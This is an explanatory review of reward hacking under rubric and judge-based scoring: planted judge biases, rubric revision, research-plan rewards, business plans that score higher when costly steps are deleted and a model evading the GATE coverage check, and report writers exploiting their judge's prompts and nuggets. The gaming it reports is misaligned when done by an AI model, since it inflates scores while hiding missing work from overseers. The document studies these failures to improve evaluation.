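Yang and colleagues rely on the argument that a fixed bias in the gold judge would shift its curve without changing the curve's shape. If the gold score at step t is Q(t) + b, where Q is the true quality and b is the constant bias, b cancels when the scores at any two steps are subtracted. A judge that wrongly credits a constant share of unmet criteria would shrink every change in quality by the same proportion, so it could not turn a rise into a fall either.

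The argument fails if b depends on the answers, because training changes the answers. The change in the gold score is then the change in quality plus the change in bias. In medicine, the late average is 3 points below the peak, so the whole decline could occur with no loss of quality if the judge became 3 points harsher as repeated headings spread. In science, the same explanation would need a shift of more than 20 points, which is much less plausible. Comparisons between runs have the same problem, since answers trained with dropout look different from answers trained without it, and the gold judge may score their style higher. Yang and colleagues cite the spread of templates as evidence that the answers got worse, but they had no independent measure of quality.

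### Biases planted in the judge

Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by biasing the judge deliberately. Wang and colleagues did this in June 2026 with CHERRL, their environment that adds a known bonus to an ordinary judge's clean score. Because the two parts of the reward are separate, the researchers can see when training starts to favour the bonus.

They dated the onset of reward hacking to the first step at which the smoothed average bonus and the smoothed share of top-scoring answers containing the feature both passed their thresholds. They repeated the calculation with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. The table covers the six runs in which hacking occurred.

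| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instruction following | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature is associated with good answers in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If the feature appears in 20% of good answers and 30% of poor ones, the odds are 0.25 and 0.43, and the ratio is 0.58. Within each task, features with higher ratios led to earlier hacking. Ordinary training favours a feature that accompanies good answers, so the model produces it more often and collects the bonus sooner. Three features per task are little evidence for a general rule. However, Wang and colleagues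 saw the same pattern when they changed the size of the bonus in some runs.

Once a shortcut appears, how fast it spreads seems to depend on how easily the model can produce it. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time for words, blessings and self-praise, but only 66% of the time for the fixed format. The fixed format was also the one that spread slowly.

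On the instruction-following task, training on the clean score raised the model's result on a separate benchmark, IFBench, from 31.7 to 33.3. Training with a planted bias lowered the result from the same starting point, to 27.3 when the bonus was for particular words or for the format, and to 23.7 when it was for self-praise.

A team without a gold judge might still detect such a shortcut from its training logs. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late answers without seeing the clean score. Its estimates of when the shortcut began were off by a total of 120 steps across the six hacked runs, whereas a simpler monitor that examined sampled steps one at a time missed three of the runs. But all the planted features leave visible traces in the text, and it may be much harder to detect this way that a judge is crediting half-met medical criteria.

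Rubric dropout would probably do little against a bias like the ones in CHERRL. The bonus is not attached to any criterion, so an answer receives it whichever criteria remain. A real judge that scored answers containing self-praise more leniently would have the same effect. Dropout can make a shortcut unreliable only if the shortcut works through a few criteria. This may be one reason such large proxy gaps remained.

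### Criteria that separate the best answers

A rubric can also fail because it gives the same score to answers of different quality. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors in ranking the best answers do the most harm. In their model, the true quality of the untrained model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an imperfect proxy changes the order of the answers but keeps the same spread of scores. Training with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the probability of an answer with proxy score u by an amount proportional to e^(u/β). The average true quality after training is therefore

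average quality = ∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du, with u from 0 to 1

where q(u) is the true quality of answers with proxy score u. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. The formula gives these averages for a correct proxy, for one that reverses the order of the worst half of answers, and for one that reverses the order of the best half:

| β | Correct order | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
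|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Errors among poor answers soon stop mattering because training makes those answers rare. Errors among the best answers cause over-optimisation, in which quality rises from 0.5 to about 0.63 and then falls. In this model, answers of equal quality get equal proxy scores, so shortcuts such as padding or self-praise are left out.

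To write criteria for the top of the range, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 draft a rubric from the prompt alone and then revise it to distinguish two strong answers. In the version that repeats this step, each revision uses the two answers from a pool that score highest under the current rubric. In one example, two answers that correctly diagnose an infected blood clot behind the eyes both score 18 out of 20. The revised rubric adds a requirement for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, along with some smaller changes. The answer that mentions imaging then scores 25 out of 27, and the other scores 22.

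They used these rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge during training. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. In the table of medical results, the "good" answers come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, where the pool of answers comes from 16 leading models.

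| Answers used to revise the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four great pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

HealthBench confirms the gain, and it is the more independent check because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and decided the win rate. This second check matters because the two scores can diverge. When Zhang and colleagues trained a conventional reward model instead, adding Gemini's answers to its data raised the win rate from 26.8% to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score at about 0.303. They suggest that the reward model had learned superficial features that a judge favours.

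The evidence on why the revised rubrics work is less clear. The varied pairs raised the rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1 on strong answers from 40.3% to 47.9%, with ties counted as errors. With four great pairs from a single model, agreement reached 49.2% but the trained model was weaker, so accuracy on strong answers cannot fully explain the improvement. In longer runs, the better rubrics delayed over-optimisation but did not eliminate it.

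### Criteria written as the model changes

A rubric written before training cannot cover every shortcut the model will learn. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria during the training of a model that searches the web and writes long answers. Each prompt starts with criteria based on an initial search. At every training step, GPT-4.1 reads the model's latest answers to the prompt and writes positive criteria for useful material the rubric lacks and negative criteria for undesirable behaviour. If the model starts copying its sources word for word, which makes its citations look accurate, a new criterion can penalise the copying.

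To keep the list short, the program drops added criteria on which all the answers score the same and keeps those on which scores vary most. A criterion that every answer meets has no effect under GRPO. But selecting for variation is risky because a shortcut that only some answers use also makes scores vary. Yang and colleagues tested POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria with varying scores within a fixed rubric. Its late medical gold score was 27.0, lower than the 28.2 from ordinary training, although they used a simplified version of the method and ran it only once. Shao and colleagues also write criteria against the shortcuts, which may offset the risk, but neither group compared the two approaches.

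The added criteria raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points over the initial criteria alone, and the difference grew during training. Over the full reinforcement learning run, the model's average on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6, so most of that gain must come from the initial criteria, the training data and the length of the run.

Changing the criteria also makes the training reward harder to interpret. If the model learns to meet an added criterion every time, that criterion is removed from the list, so the reward can stay flat or fall while the answers improve. Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward did not necessarily mean higher benchmark scores. A team using this method therefore depends even more on a held-out criterion to tell whether training is working.

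### Expert judgements of research plans

In all these results, language models graded the answers, even where experts had written the criteria. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) also asked human experts to compare outputs from before and after training. Their model writes a plan for a given research goal, and a frozen copy of the original model grades the plan against ten criteria drawn from a published paper. The criteria stay fixed during training, but they are harder to satisfy with a passing mention, because each counts only if the relevant part of the plan breaks none of seven general rules, which cover matters such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and unnecessary cost. Plans longer than 750 words are penalised, which prevents the growth in length seen in the medical runs.

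The frozen grader's scores rose throughout training, but after about step 120 they began to diverge from those of a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4. Later plans contained more unnecessary detail. Goel and colleagues kept the model from step 100.

Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared the trained model's plans with the original model's on 100 research goals, with three experts for each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons and gave its plans an average rating of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original model's. The experts had no part in training or in choosing the checkpoint, so these results are good evidence of a real gain. They did not agree on every quality.

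| Quality | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research outcome | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

As with the medical answers, the model's plans became more thorough but somewhat less simple. Claude Sonnet 4 had detected part of this during training, when it marked the plans as less efficient in cost and effort while the frozen grader marked them as more efficient.

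Goel and colleagues also report that all three experts preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's for 2. This adds little to the 70% figure, because if each expert had independently preferred the trained model's plan with 70% probability, all three would have chosen it for about 34 of the 100 goals and rejected it for about 3. The votes are therefore evidence of an average improvement, but little evidence of which particular plans were better.

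The experts judged only machine learning plans, and nobody carried the plans out. The gains reported for medicine and other sciences are based on judgements by a panel of three language models, including the Claude model used to guide development. On the machine learning plans, a similar panel agreed only modestly with the experts (kappa 0.297).

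## Plans that score higher after parts are deleted

Under the fixed criteria that Goel and colleagues used, a research plan lost credit for each required part it left out. Some scoring rules have no list of required parts. They lower a plan's score for weak steps but not for missing ones, so deleting the weakest step can raise the score. In *Win by Silence*, published in July 2026, Manchuliantsau measured this effect in business plans for start-ups and tested how well the GATE program prevents it.

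Language models write these plans and classify their steps, but ordinary code calculates the score. Manchuliantsau (2026), in *From Checker to Forecaster*, describes the scoring system. A plan is a chain of steps, each with a starting state, a target state, a cost c and a probability of success p. The company pays for a step only if all the earlier ones have succeeded, and it obtains the final value V only if every step succeeds. For n steps, the score is the expected value

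score = −c₁ + p₁(−c₂ + p₂(… + pₙV))

Each step's probability starts from a table value for its type, and evidence against the step can cut it by almost half. Each step's cost has a minimum that also depends on its type. If the plan does not mention a step, the score includes no cost or probability for it.

### Why deletion raises the score

In an invented plan for a home medical test, four changes have to happen before the company earns $100 million. The plan handles the second badly because it includes no clinical data to support the application for approval.

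| Step | Required change | Cost | Probability | Value of the plan from this step on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design to working prototype | 1 | 0.8 | −0.88 |
| 2 | Prototype to approved device | 6 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 3 | Approved device to pharmacy contract | 2 | 0.5 | 20.50 |
| 4 | Pharmacy contract to national sales | 5 | 0.5 | 45.00 |

The whole plan scores −0.88. If the company adds a clinical trial, the cost of step 2 rises to 8, its probability rises to 0.6, and the plan's score rises to 2.44. If the author instead deletes step 2 and writes that step 1 leads straight to an approved device, the score rises to 15.40, even though the device still needs approval and the plan no longer includes a way to get it.

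With R for the value of the plan from a given step on, deleting step k changes the score by

Δₖ = (p₁ × … × pₖ₋₁) × [cₖ + (1 − pₖ)Rₖ₊₁]

The first factor is the probability of reaching the step. The bracket adds the step's cost to the value the plan risked losing there, both of which deletion removes from the calculation. In the example, the score changes by 0.8 × (6 + 0.7 × 20.5) = 16.28. Deleting the step has the same effect on the score as reducing its cost to zero and making it certain to succeed, so when the later steps have positive value, no real repair of the step can raise the score more. The gain is largest for high-cost steps that are likely to fail, which are the ones a plan most needs to address.

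Deleting step k lowers the score only if the later steps are worth less than −cₖ/(1 − pₖ) on average. With a cost of 2 and a success probability of 0.5, that threshold is −4. If the later steps lose more than 4 on average, the chance that step k fails and ends the plan early saves more than the step costs.

Merging steps can have the same effect. Correctly merged, steps 2 and 3 have an expected cost of 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.6 and a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the score does not change. But if the author describes the merged step as "reach the pharmacy market" and the code gives it the cost and probability of an ordinary sales contract, the score again leaves out the cost and risk of getting approval.

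A simple average can also reward omission. Manchuliantsau describes a separate total in the same system, which averages a model's scores for individual criteria and excludes missing criteria from the denominator. If four equally weighted criteria score 80, 80, 80 and 20, the average is 65, but it rises to 80 if the last one is missing.

### Deletions from 26 plans

Manchuliantsau applied the deletion formula to 26 plans fixed in advance. They appear to come from the companion paper's cohort of companies that joined the start-up programme Y Combinator between 2012 and 2014. The test allowed any step except the first and last to be deleted, which gave 57 possible deletions. That is about two per plan, so the average plan had about four steps.

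All 57 changes in score matched the formula. This confirms that the code works as described, but it is not independent evidence, because the formula follows from the scoring rule by algebra. The empirical result is that each of the 26 plans had at least one deletion that raised its score. In a later check with newly generated plans, the score moved in the same direction as in the original result in 14 of 15 cases.

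### The coverage test

GATE works from typed records that give each step's starting state, its target state and what it needs to get from one to the other. A material change between states creates an *obligation*, which the plan discharges if its recorded steps account for the change. The program reconstructs a registry of these obligations from the plan. GATE does not release a score if any material change is left uncovered.

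In the example, the shortened plan moves from a design to an approved device, but its only step before that point builds a prototype. Nothing in the plan accounts for the approval, so GATE would withhold the score of 15.40. A companion rule, DOCK, would give the plan a score but leave out the final value that depends on the approval. If the company still pays for the remaining steps, the shortened plan scores −4.60 under DOCK, worse than its −0.88 before the deletion.

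GATE gave no score to the 26 plans with a deleted step and scored all 26 honest plans. With only 26 honest plans, the 95% interval for the share wrongly refused a score runs from 0% to about 13%. The honest plans were also easy cases, because each had a step for every change it described. A harder test would include plans whose writers had removed a step for a good reason, for example because the device did not need approval. In classical planning research, such deletions are acceptable if the shorter plan still completes the same task.

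Asking a language model to look for missing steps would probably work less well. *C2-Faith* found that judges treat text that reads smoothly as if it were complete, and that DeepSeek-V3.1's coverage scores were almost unrelated to the true ranking when 10% to 30% of the middle steps were missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight judge designs on pairs of clinical notes, one complete and one flawed. The judges picked out the flawed note in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was added or altered text, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Ties counted as half a success, and guessing would score 50%.

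### What happened when a model saw the gate's verdict

In the optimiser experiment, a language model revised each of the 26 plans five times. It was asked to raise the score and required to keep the plan's final goal. It could add, merge or remove steps, but was not told that removing one could raise the score. The code recalculated every cost and probability, so the model could not raise the score just by writing in better numbers.

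With only the score as feedback, the model found uncovered plans that scored higher than the original in 21 of 26 cases (95% interval about 62% to 91%). Its instructions listed removing steps as an option, but it had to discover that doing so raised the score. The two conditions of the experiment together took 269 model calls and cost $5.96.

In the second condition, the model also saw GATE's verdict and the list of missing obligations.

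| Result | Score only | Score, verdict and missing obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with a strict covered improvement | 1 of 26 | 13 of 26 |
| Plans with an uncovered version that beat the original | 21 of 26 | 17 of 26 |

"Strict" appears to describe the gain in score, as in a strict inequality, and to be unrelated to strict coverage. On this reading, a strict covered improvement is a covered plan that scores higher than the original, and a tie would be a non-strict improvement.

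The rise from 1 to 13 is unlikely to be chance. A sign test on the 26 plans gives a p-value between 0.0005 and 0.002, depending on whether the one early success was also among the 13. After a refusal, the model's next revision restored coverage in 47 of 54 cases. GATE therefore changed what the model searched for as well as filtering the results. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the verdict from that of the list, because the model received both together.

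Uncovered plans that beat the original still appeared in 17 of 26 cases. Since 13 and 17 add up to four more than 26, the model must have produced both kinds of result for at least four plans. Manchuliantsau found the uncovered versions with a separate measure that compares a revised plan with the original chain of steps. It marks a skipped stage even if the revised plan's own records show no outstanding obligation.

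That separate measure was needed because the gate was no longer a held-out criterion. The model could see from the list of missing obligations what its records had to contain, so passing the gate became part of the task. A pass in the first condition is some evidence of how the model plans when nobody asks it for coverage, but in the second condition the model may have added the missing work or only learned to fill in the required records.

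Showing the model the gate can still be worthwhile. If a developer wants complete plans, withholding the list of omissions makes the task harder for no benefit. But the developer then needs another way to measure completeness, such as a set of obligations that the model never sees. The experiment does this by comparing each revision with the original chain, though this would also flag a revision that reached the same goal by another valid route.

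### Obligations written by the author of the plan

Manchuliantsau next told a model exactly how the gate worked and let it write the plan and its state records together. The experiment used six plans and 169 model calls to compare the original gate with two repairs, first separately and then together. One repair required the assets named in a step to appear in the source text about the company. The other set a minimum cost based on the size of the change a step claimed, so that describing less work no longer made the change cheaper.

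| Version of the gate | Evaded all obligations | Scored above the honest plan | Median gain | Turned a negative score into zero or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | $27.39 million | 5 of 6 |
| Assets must appear in the source | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | $60.83 million | 5 of 6 |
| Minimum cost for each change | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | $4.69 million | 1 of 6 |
| Both repairs | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | −$0.55 million | 0 of 6 |

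The model evaded the obligations at its first revision in all six plans under every version. GATE reconstructs the registry from the plan, so a model that writes consistent records can leave out both the work and the obligation. Requiring source text did not help, because a quotation can show that an asset exists without showing that the step does the missing work.

The minimum costs made evasion less profitable. In the home-test example, suppose the step from a design to an approved device must cost at least 7, the combined cost of building the prototype and getting approval. The shortened plan's score then falls from 15.40 to 9.40, still far above the honest plan's −0.88. The rule restores the missing cost but not the missing risk, and the missing risk accounts for most of the gain in this example. A higher minimum could cancel the gain, but it would also penalise honest authors who had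 found a cheaper route.

Six plans are too few to estimate how well the repairs work. On a sign test, the fall from 6 to 3 plans that beat the honest version gives a p-value of 0.25, and the fall from 5 to 0 in the last column gives 0.06. The median is negative even though three of the six plans still gained, because Manchuliantsau reports the lower of the two middle values.

The sequence of repairs is an example of what Wahi calls co-adaptation, in which a system exploits an evaluator, developers repair the evaluator, and the next round of optimisation responds to the repair. Developers therefore need to retest a gate that stops the first shortcut, using a model that has information about the change.

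Model-written records can overstate what has been established, even without an adversary. In the companion study, Manchuliantsau found that the first step was labelled as already observed in 58% of the generated chains, probably because a brief product description was treated as proof of demand. If a model wrongly records an obligation as already met, that obligation would not lead to a refusal.

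Omissions are easier to check for in clinical notes, because the consultation transcript provides a list of facts that the note's author cannot change. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* extracted these facts with a method that recovered 646 of the 650 that people had listed for the same consultations. A pipeline that checked each fact against the note flagged 24.6% of notes with omissions and 2.7% of complete notes, compared with 8.3% and 6.5% for the best ordinary scoring judge. The independent list therefore helped considerably, but the pipeline still missed about three-quarters of the notes with omissions.

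Omissions were especially hard to detect when a restatement of the missing fact remained elsewhere in the note. A plan can have the same problem. The pharmacy step in the example still refers to an approved device, so a reader may assume that the plan has dealt with approval. A business plan has no transcript to check it against, so an expert would have to list the obligations before seeing the plan.

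### Omission under other scores

*Win by Silence* covers one scoring system, and its author is developing a commercial version of the method. Studies by other groups do not replicate its experiments but report similar shortcuts in mathematics and question answering.

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model with a reward based 40% on the share of steps marked correct and 60% on the verdict on the whole solution. A solution with four correct steps out of five and a favourable verdict scores 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 = 0.92. If the model writes the same solution as one step and the grader accepts it, the score is 1. Models learned to merge their steps in this way, and another of the rewards led them to inflate the number of steps. In *Stop Summation* (2025), the model also came to write everything as a single very long step, but because the method of comparing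 answers penalised solutions with more steps.

Rewards for factual accuracy can also favour leaving claims out. If 8 of an answer's 10 claims are correct, deleting the two wrong ones raises its accuracy from 80% to 100%, even if the question needed correct versions of both. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model trained for accuracy learned to give overly brief answers. The researchers first tried rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, but this did not meaningfully increase the number of claims. They suspect that the judge kept preferring the shorter answers because the original model's longer ones contained so many errors. A reward based directly on the number of claims made the answers longer but somewhat less accurate.

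A model rewarded for the share of its claims that are correct can also raise its score by adding claims that are almost certainly true. If 8 of an answer's 10 claims are correct, adding 8 more correct claims raises its accuracy from 80% to 89%. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) trained a model on accuracy alone. Accuracy rose by 24.7 percentage points, and the number of supported claims also increased. A judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time, apparently because some of the added facts were not relevant. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept most of the gain in accuracy. A scoring rule that ignores omissions therefore lets a model raise its score by deleting claims, but whether the model learns to do so depends on what else it can do to raise the score.

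An answer that says nothing passes every criterion that forbids errors, so adding such criteria to correct the medical rubrics requires care. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that writes and revises rubrics, looks for these criteria and rewrites them. It would replace "Does not fabricate data" with a requirement to use the values given in the prompt to compute the result. It keeps prohibitions where they are necessary for safety or are the only sensible way to test correctness. In the home-test plan, deleting the discussion of approval would satisfy "makes no unsupported claim about approval" but not "explains how the device will obtain approval".

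### Whether a covered plan is a better plan

The 13 covered improvements are measured by the staged score, which is itself a proxy. Coverage removes one way of inflating that score, but it does not show that the steps would work or that the company should attempt them. A plan can cover every obligation with steps that are vague, unnecessary or badly ordered.

The evidence that the staged score predicts success is weak. In the companion study, Manchuliantsau applied several scoring methods to 21 of the companies, 6 of which later did well. Scoring the whole company description gave an AUC of 0.756, meaning a 75.6% chance that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure. Splitting the description into steps and applying the staged formula lowered the AUC by 0.144, to about 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.471 to 0.176, so the sample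 does not establish which method is better.

The estimated size of the final market influenced the staged ranking more than the step probabilities did. Multiplying the step probabilities gave an AUC of 0.333, so by that measure the companies that later succeeded tended to rank below those that did not. Manchuliantsau suggests that ambitious plans contain more steps, and every extra step reduces the product. This score, too, can therefore favour a plan that leaves steps out.

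These plans are also poor material for judging quality. A model inferred each chain from a one-sentence description, so the steps do not record what the company intended to do. Manchuliantsau does not claim that GATE helps founders or investors make better decisions. Experts could compare the covered and uncovered versions without knowing which was which, as they did with Goel and colleagues' research plans, but *Win by Silence* includes no such comparison.

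## Cited reports and the facts they should cover

Nobody had an independent list of what each business plan needed to include. Such a list is easier to write for a report based on a fixed collection of documents, because assessors can read them and note the facts a good report should contain. Assessors at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organises each year, first scored answers this way in 2003. Each fact on the list is called a *nugget*, and a person or a language model checks which nuggets an answer contains.

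The answers now usually come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches the documents and a language model writes a report that cites what the search found. A developer can raise the nugget score by making the system find more of the right facts, or by building parts of the scoring method into it.

### Lenient and strict scores

Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, divide nuggets into two classes. A *vital* nugget must appear in any good answer, while an *okay* nugget is useful but not essential. The checker labels each nugget as fully supported, partially supported or not supported, where "supported" means that the answer contains the fact. With N for the number of nuggets, F for the number fully supported and P for the number partially supported:

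strict score = F / N

lenient score = (F + 0.5 × P) / N

The main measure in *The Great Nugget Recall* is the strict score on vital nuggets alone. An earlier report on the same evaluation, by Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, also defines the lenient score and gives every label for one answer. The question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade, and GPT-4o wrote the answer. A model wrote and checked one list of nuggets. For the other list, an assessor edited a model's draft and checked the answer by hand. The labels give these scores:

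| Nuggets | Number | Full | Partial | Lenient score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's list, vital | 9 | 4 | 3 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Model's list, all | 15 | 6 | 7 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Assessor's list, vital | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Assessor's list, all | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Half credit adds 17 points to the model's score on vital nuggets, but changing the list and the checker changes the score more. The answer states that rulers took captives to the coast and sold them to European traders. The model gave full credit for a nugget about transporting captives to coastal slave forts, much as the medical judges accepted partial statements. The assessor gave no credit, presumably because the answer does not mention forts. But the assessor gave full credit for the nugget about exchanging captives for firearms, while the model gave only half.

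GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors on average. For 36 questions with human-edited nuggets, assessors marked 35.6% of nuggets as fully supported and 6.6% as partially supported, while GPT-4o marked 27.2% and 18.7%. The lenient formula gives half credit for partial support, which brings the averages to about 39% and 37% and hides most of the disagreement.

Pradeep and colleagues also compared how automatic and manual scores ranked 45 submissions. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. When GPT-4o both wrote and checked the nuggets, its ranking agreed with the one from human-edited nuggets and human checking at τ = 0.887, which means they disagreed on about 6% of pairs if there were no ties. When assessors wrote the nuggets from scratch, τ was 0.727, or disagreement on about 14% of pairs. Part of the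 drop comes from having only 20 questions, since τ for the first comparison falls to 0.826 on a subset of that size.

Agreement on single questions was much weaker, averaging 0.490 when the model wrote and checked the nuggets and 0.662 when it only checked the human-edited ones. The automatic score can therefore rank systems over many questions, but it is unreliable for judging which of two reports on one question is better. Agreement on existing systems also does not guarantee agreement on systems that developers build around the scoring method.

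### A system with access to its judge's prompts and nuggets

*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a system could gain from such access, using 19 report requests from TREC 2024 and a collection of ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Persian. Assessors read relevant documents in the original languages and wrote 10 to 20 nuggets per request, each a question with its correct answers. They did this without a language model, so any overlap between a system's output and the nuggets could not come from a shared draft.

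The judge was Auto-ARGUE, a program that prompts a language model to check each sentence of a report for nuggets and to check whether the cited document supports the sentence. Dietz and colleagues built a report-writing system, CRUCIBLE, on the same plan:

1. A model writes its own questions and answers about what the report should cover.
2. A search returns the 20 highest-ranked documents.
3. The model extracts passages that answer the questions and writes a self-contained sentence from each.
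4. For each question, the system keeps up to 1, 5 or 20 sentences, depending on the length of the report, and cites their sources.

The same model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote the reports and judged them. Three of the measures were:

nugget recall = nuggets covered / nuggets on the assessors' list

nugget density = nuggets covered / sentences in the report

citation support = citations that support their sentence / all citations

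Nugget recall is a form of coverage. The other two measures can rise when a system deletes text, as can the accuracy rewards in question answering. If a ten-sentence report covers 6 of 12 nuggets, deleting three sentences that contain no nuggets raises density from 0.60 to 0.86 and leaves recall at 0.50.

Dietz and colleagues altered CRUCIBLE in two ways. In the first, they ran the judge's prompts on the candidate sentences and discarded any that failed before the system chose which sentences to keep. The prompts checked the sentences against CRUCIBLE's own questions, so this version still did not use the assessors' nuggets. In the second, they replaced CRUCIBLE's questions with those nuggets.

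| What CRUCIBLE used | Result |
|---|---|
| Judge's prompt for citations | Citation support rose by 18–20% |
| Judge's prompt for nuggets | Nugget density rose by 11–140%, depending on report length |
| Assessors' nuggets | Nugget recall rose by 44–59% |
| Judge's prompts and assessors' nuggets | All measures reached 0.97–0.99 |

The percentages are relative to the unaltered system, so a 20% rise from 0.80 would give 0.96. Filtering with the prompts generally lowered nugget recall, as expected from a step that only removes sentences. In the last row, recall and density are both close to 1, so the report must have had about one sentence for each nugget. It was close to an answer key written as prose, and Dietz and colleagues do not regard its scores as a real achievement.

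Complete knowledge of the nuggets is an extreme case, but CRUCIBLE generated some of them unaided. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, its questions and the assessors' list both included how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson. A sentence written for one question can also answer another. The sentence written for CRUCIBLE's question about how many Roundup cases Bayer had lost also covered the assessors' question about what the lawsuits alleged.

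The automatic judge produced all the scores in these experiments, so they do not show whether readers would have found the altered reports better. The researchers themselves compared two reports on one topic, one from the unaltered system and one from the version with both the prompts and the nuggets. They disagreed about which contained more relevant facts. The unaltered report had a wide range of figures on court cases and settlements, while the altered one identified the companies and people involved more clearly. One team member also found the altered report's citations more faithful. One pair of reports is weak evidence of the average effect, but in this comparison a near-perfect score had not produced an obviously better report.

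### Circularity

*Circularity* arises when a system uses parts of the method that will evaluate it. The evaluation is then no longer a held-out criterion, even if the developer did not intend to exploit it. For example, a developer might filter citations with the evaluation's published prompt because it works well.

Filtering a report with the same judge that later scores it can improve the report but make its score unreliable. Suppose, as an invented example, that citations support 70% of a system's candidate sentences. The judge accepts 95% of the supported sentences and some of the unsupported ones. The system keeps only the sentences the judge accepts, and the judge gives the same verdicts when it scores the report.

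| Unsupported sentences the judge accepts | Automatic score, before and after | True share supported, before and after | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.755, then 1.00 | 0.70, then 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 80% | 0.905, then 1.00 | 0.70, then 0.73 | 0.37 |

Both filters remove more bad sentences than good ones, so both make the report more reliable. But the automatic score is perfect in both cases, so distinguishing a useful filter from one that hardly works requires human grades.

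### Human grades of filtered reports

Dietz and colleagues entered versions of CRUCIBLE in TREC 2025, which has several competitions called tracks. In the RAGTIME track, where systems write reports from news articles in four languages, citation filtering raised the automatic citation support score from 0.83 to 0.99. The approaches differed little, scoring from 0.97 to 0.99. In the RAG track, where people graded the citations, different methods scored from 0.59 to 0.80. Dietz and colleagues conclude that filtering exploited a weakness in the automatic judge.

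The two tracks used different documents, requests and scoring rules. The human score was weighted precision, which *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with a three-sentence answer. One sentence has a citation that partially supports it, one has a citation that fully supports it, and one has no citation. Weighted precision leaves out the uncited sentence, so the score is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. Dividing by all three sentences gives 0.50. Assessors also checked only the first citation for each sentence. Comparing the tracks therefore cannot show how much of CRUCIBLE's gain in RAGTIME was real.

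*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison, with automatic and human scores for the same short reports. For both scores, a sentence counts as supported only if each of its citations fully supports it. Nine submissions with names beginning "cru", apparently versions of CRUCIBLE, have both scores. The table compares three of them with the organisers' baseline.

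| Submission | Automatic support | Human support | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 0.771 | 0.550 | 0.221 |
| CRUCIBLE, highest automatic score | 0.961 | 0.559 | 0.402 |
| CRUCIBLE, highest human score | 0.934 | 0.643 | 0.291 |
| CRUCIBLE, lowest automatic score | 0.827 | 0.487 | 0.340 |

The CRUCIBLE version with the highest automatic score beat the baseline by 19 points on that score but by only 1 point on the human score. Another version had the highest human support score of any submission, so CRUCIBLE's approach to citations has merit, but the automatic scores exaggerated it. Lawrie and colleagues conclude that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems with reasonable checks. The automatic scores fit that conclusion much better than the human scores, none of which exceeded 0.643.

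GPT-5 Mini supplied 7,961 of the 25,032 citation labels used in the human scores, because an error in distributing the work had left them missing. It was strict enough that treating all the missing labels as unsupported would give almost the same ranking of submissions, so the human scores may be somewhat too low. Uniform strictness would not explain why CRUCIBLE's lead nearly disappeared, but the missing labels could affect the comparison if some submissions had more of them than others.

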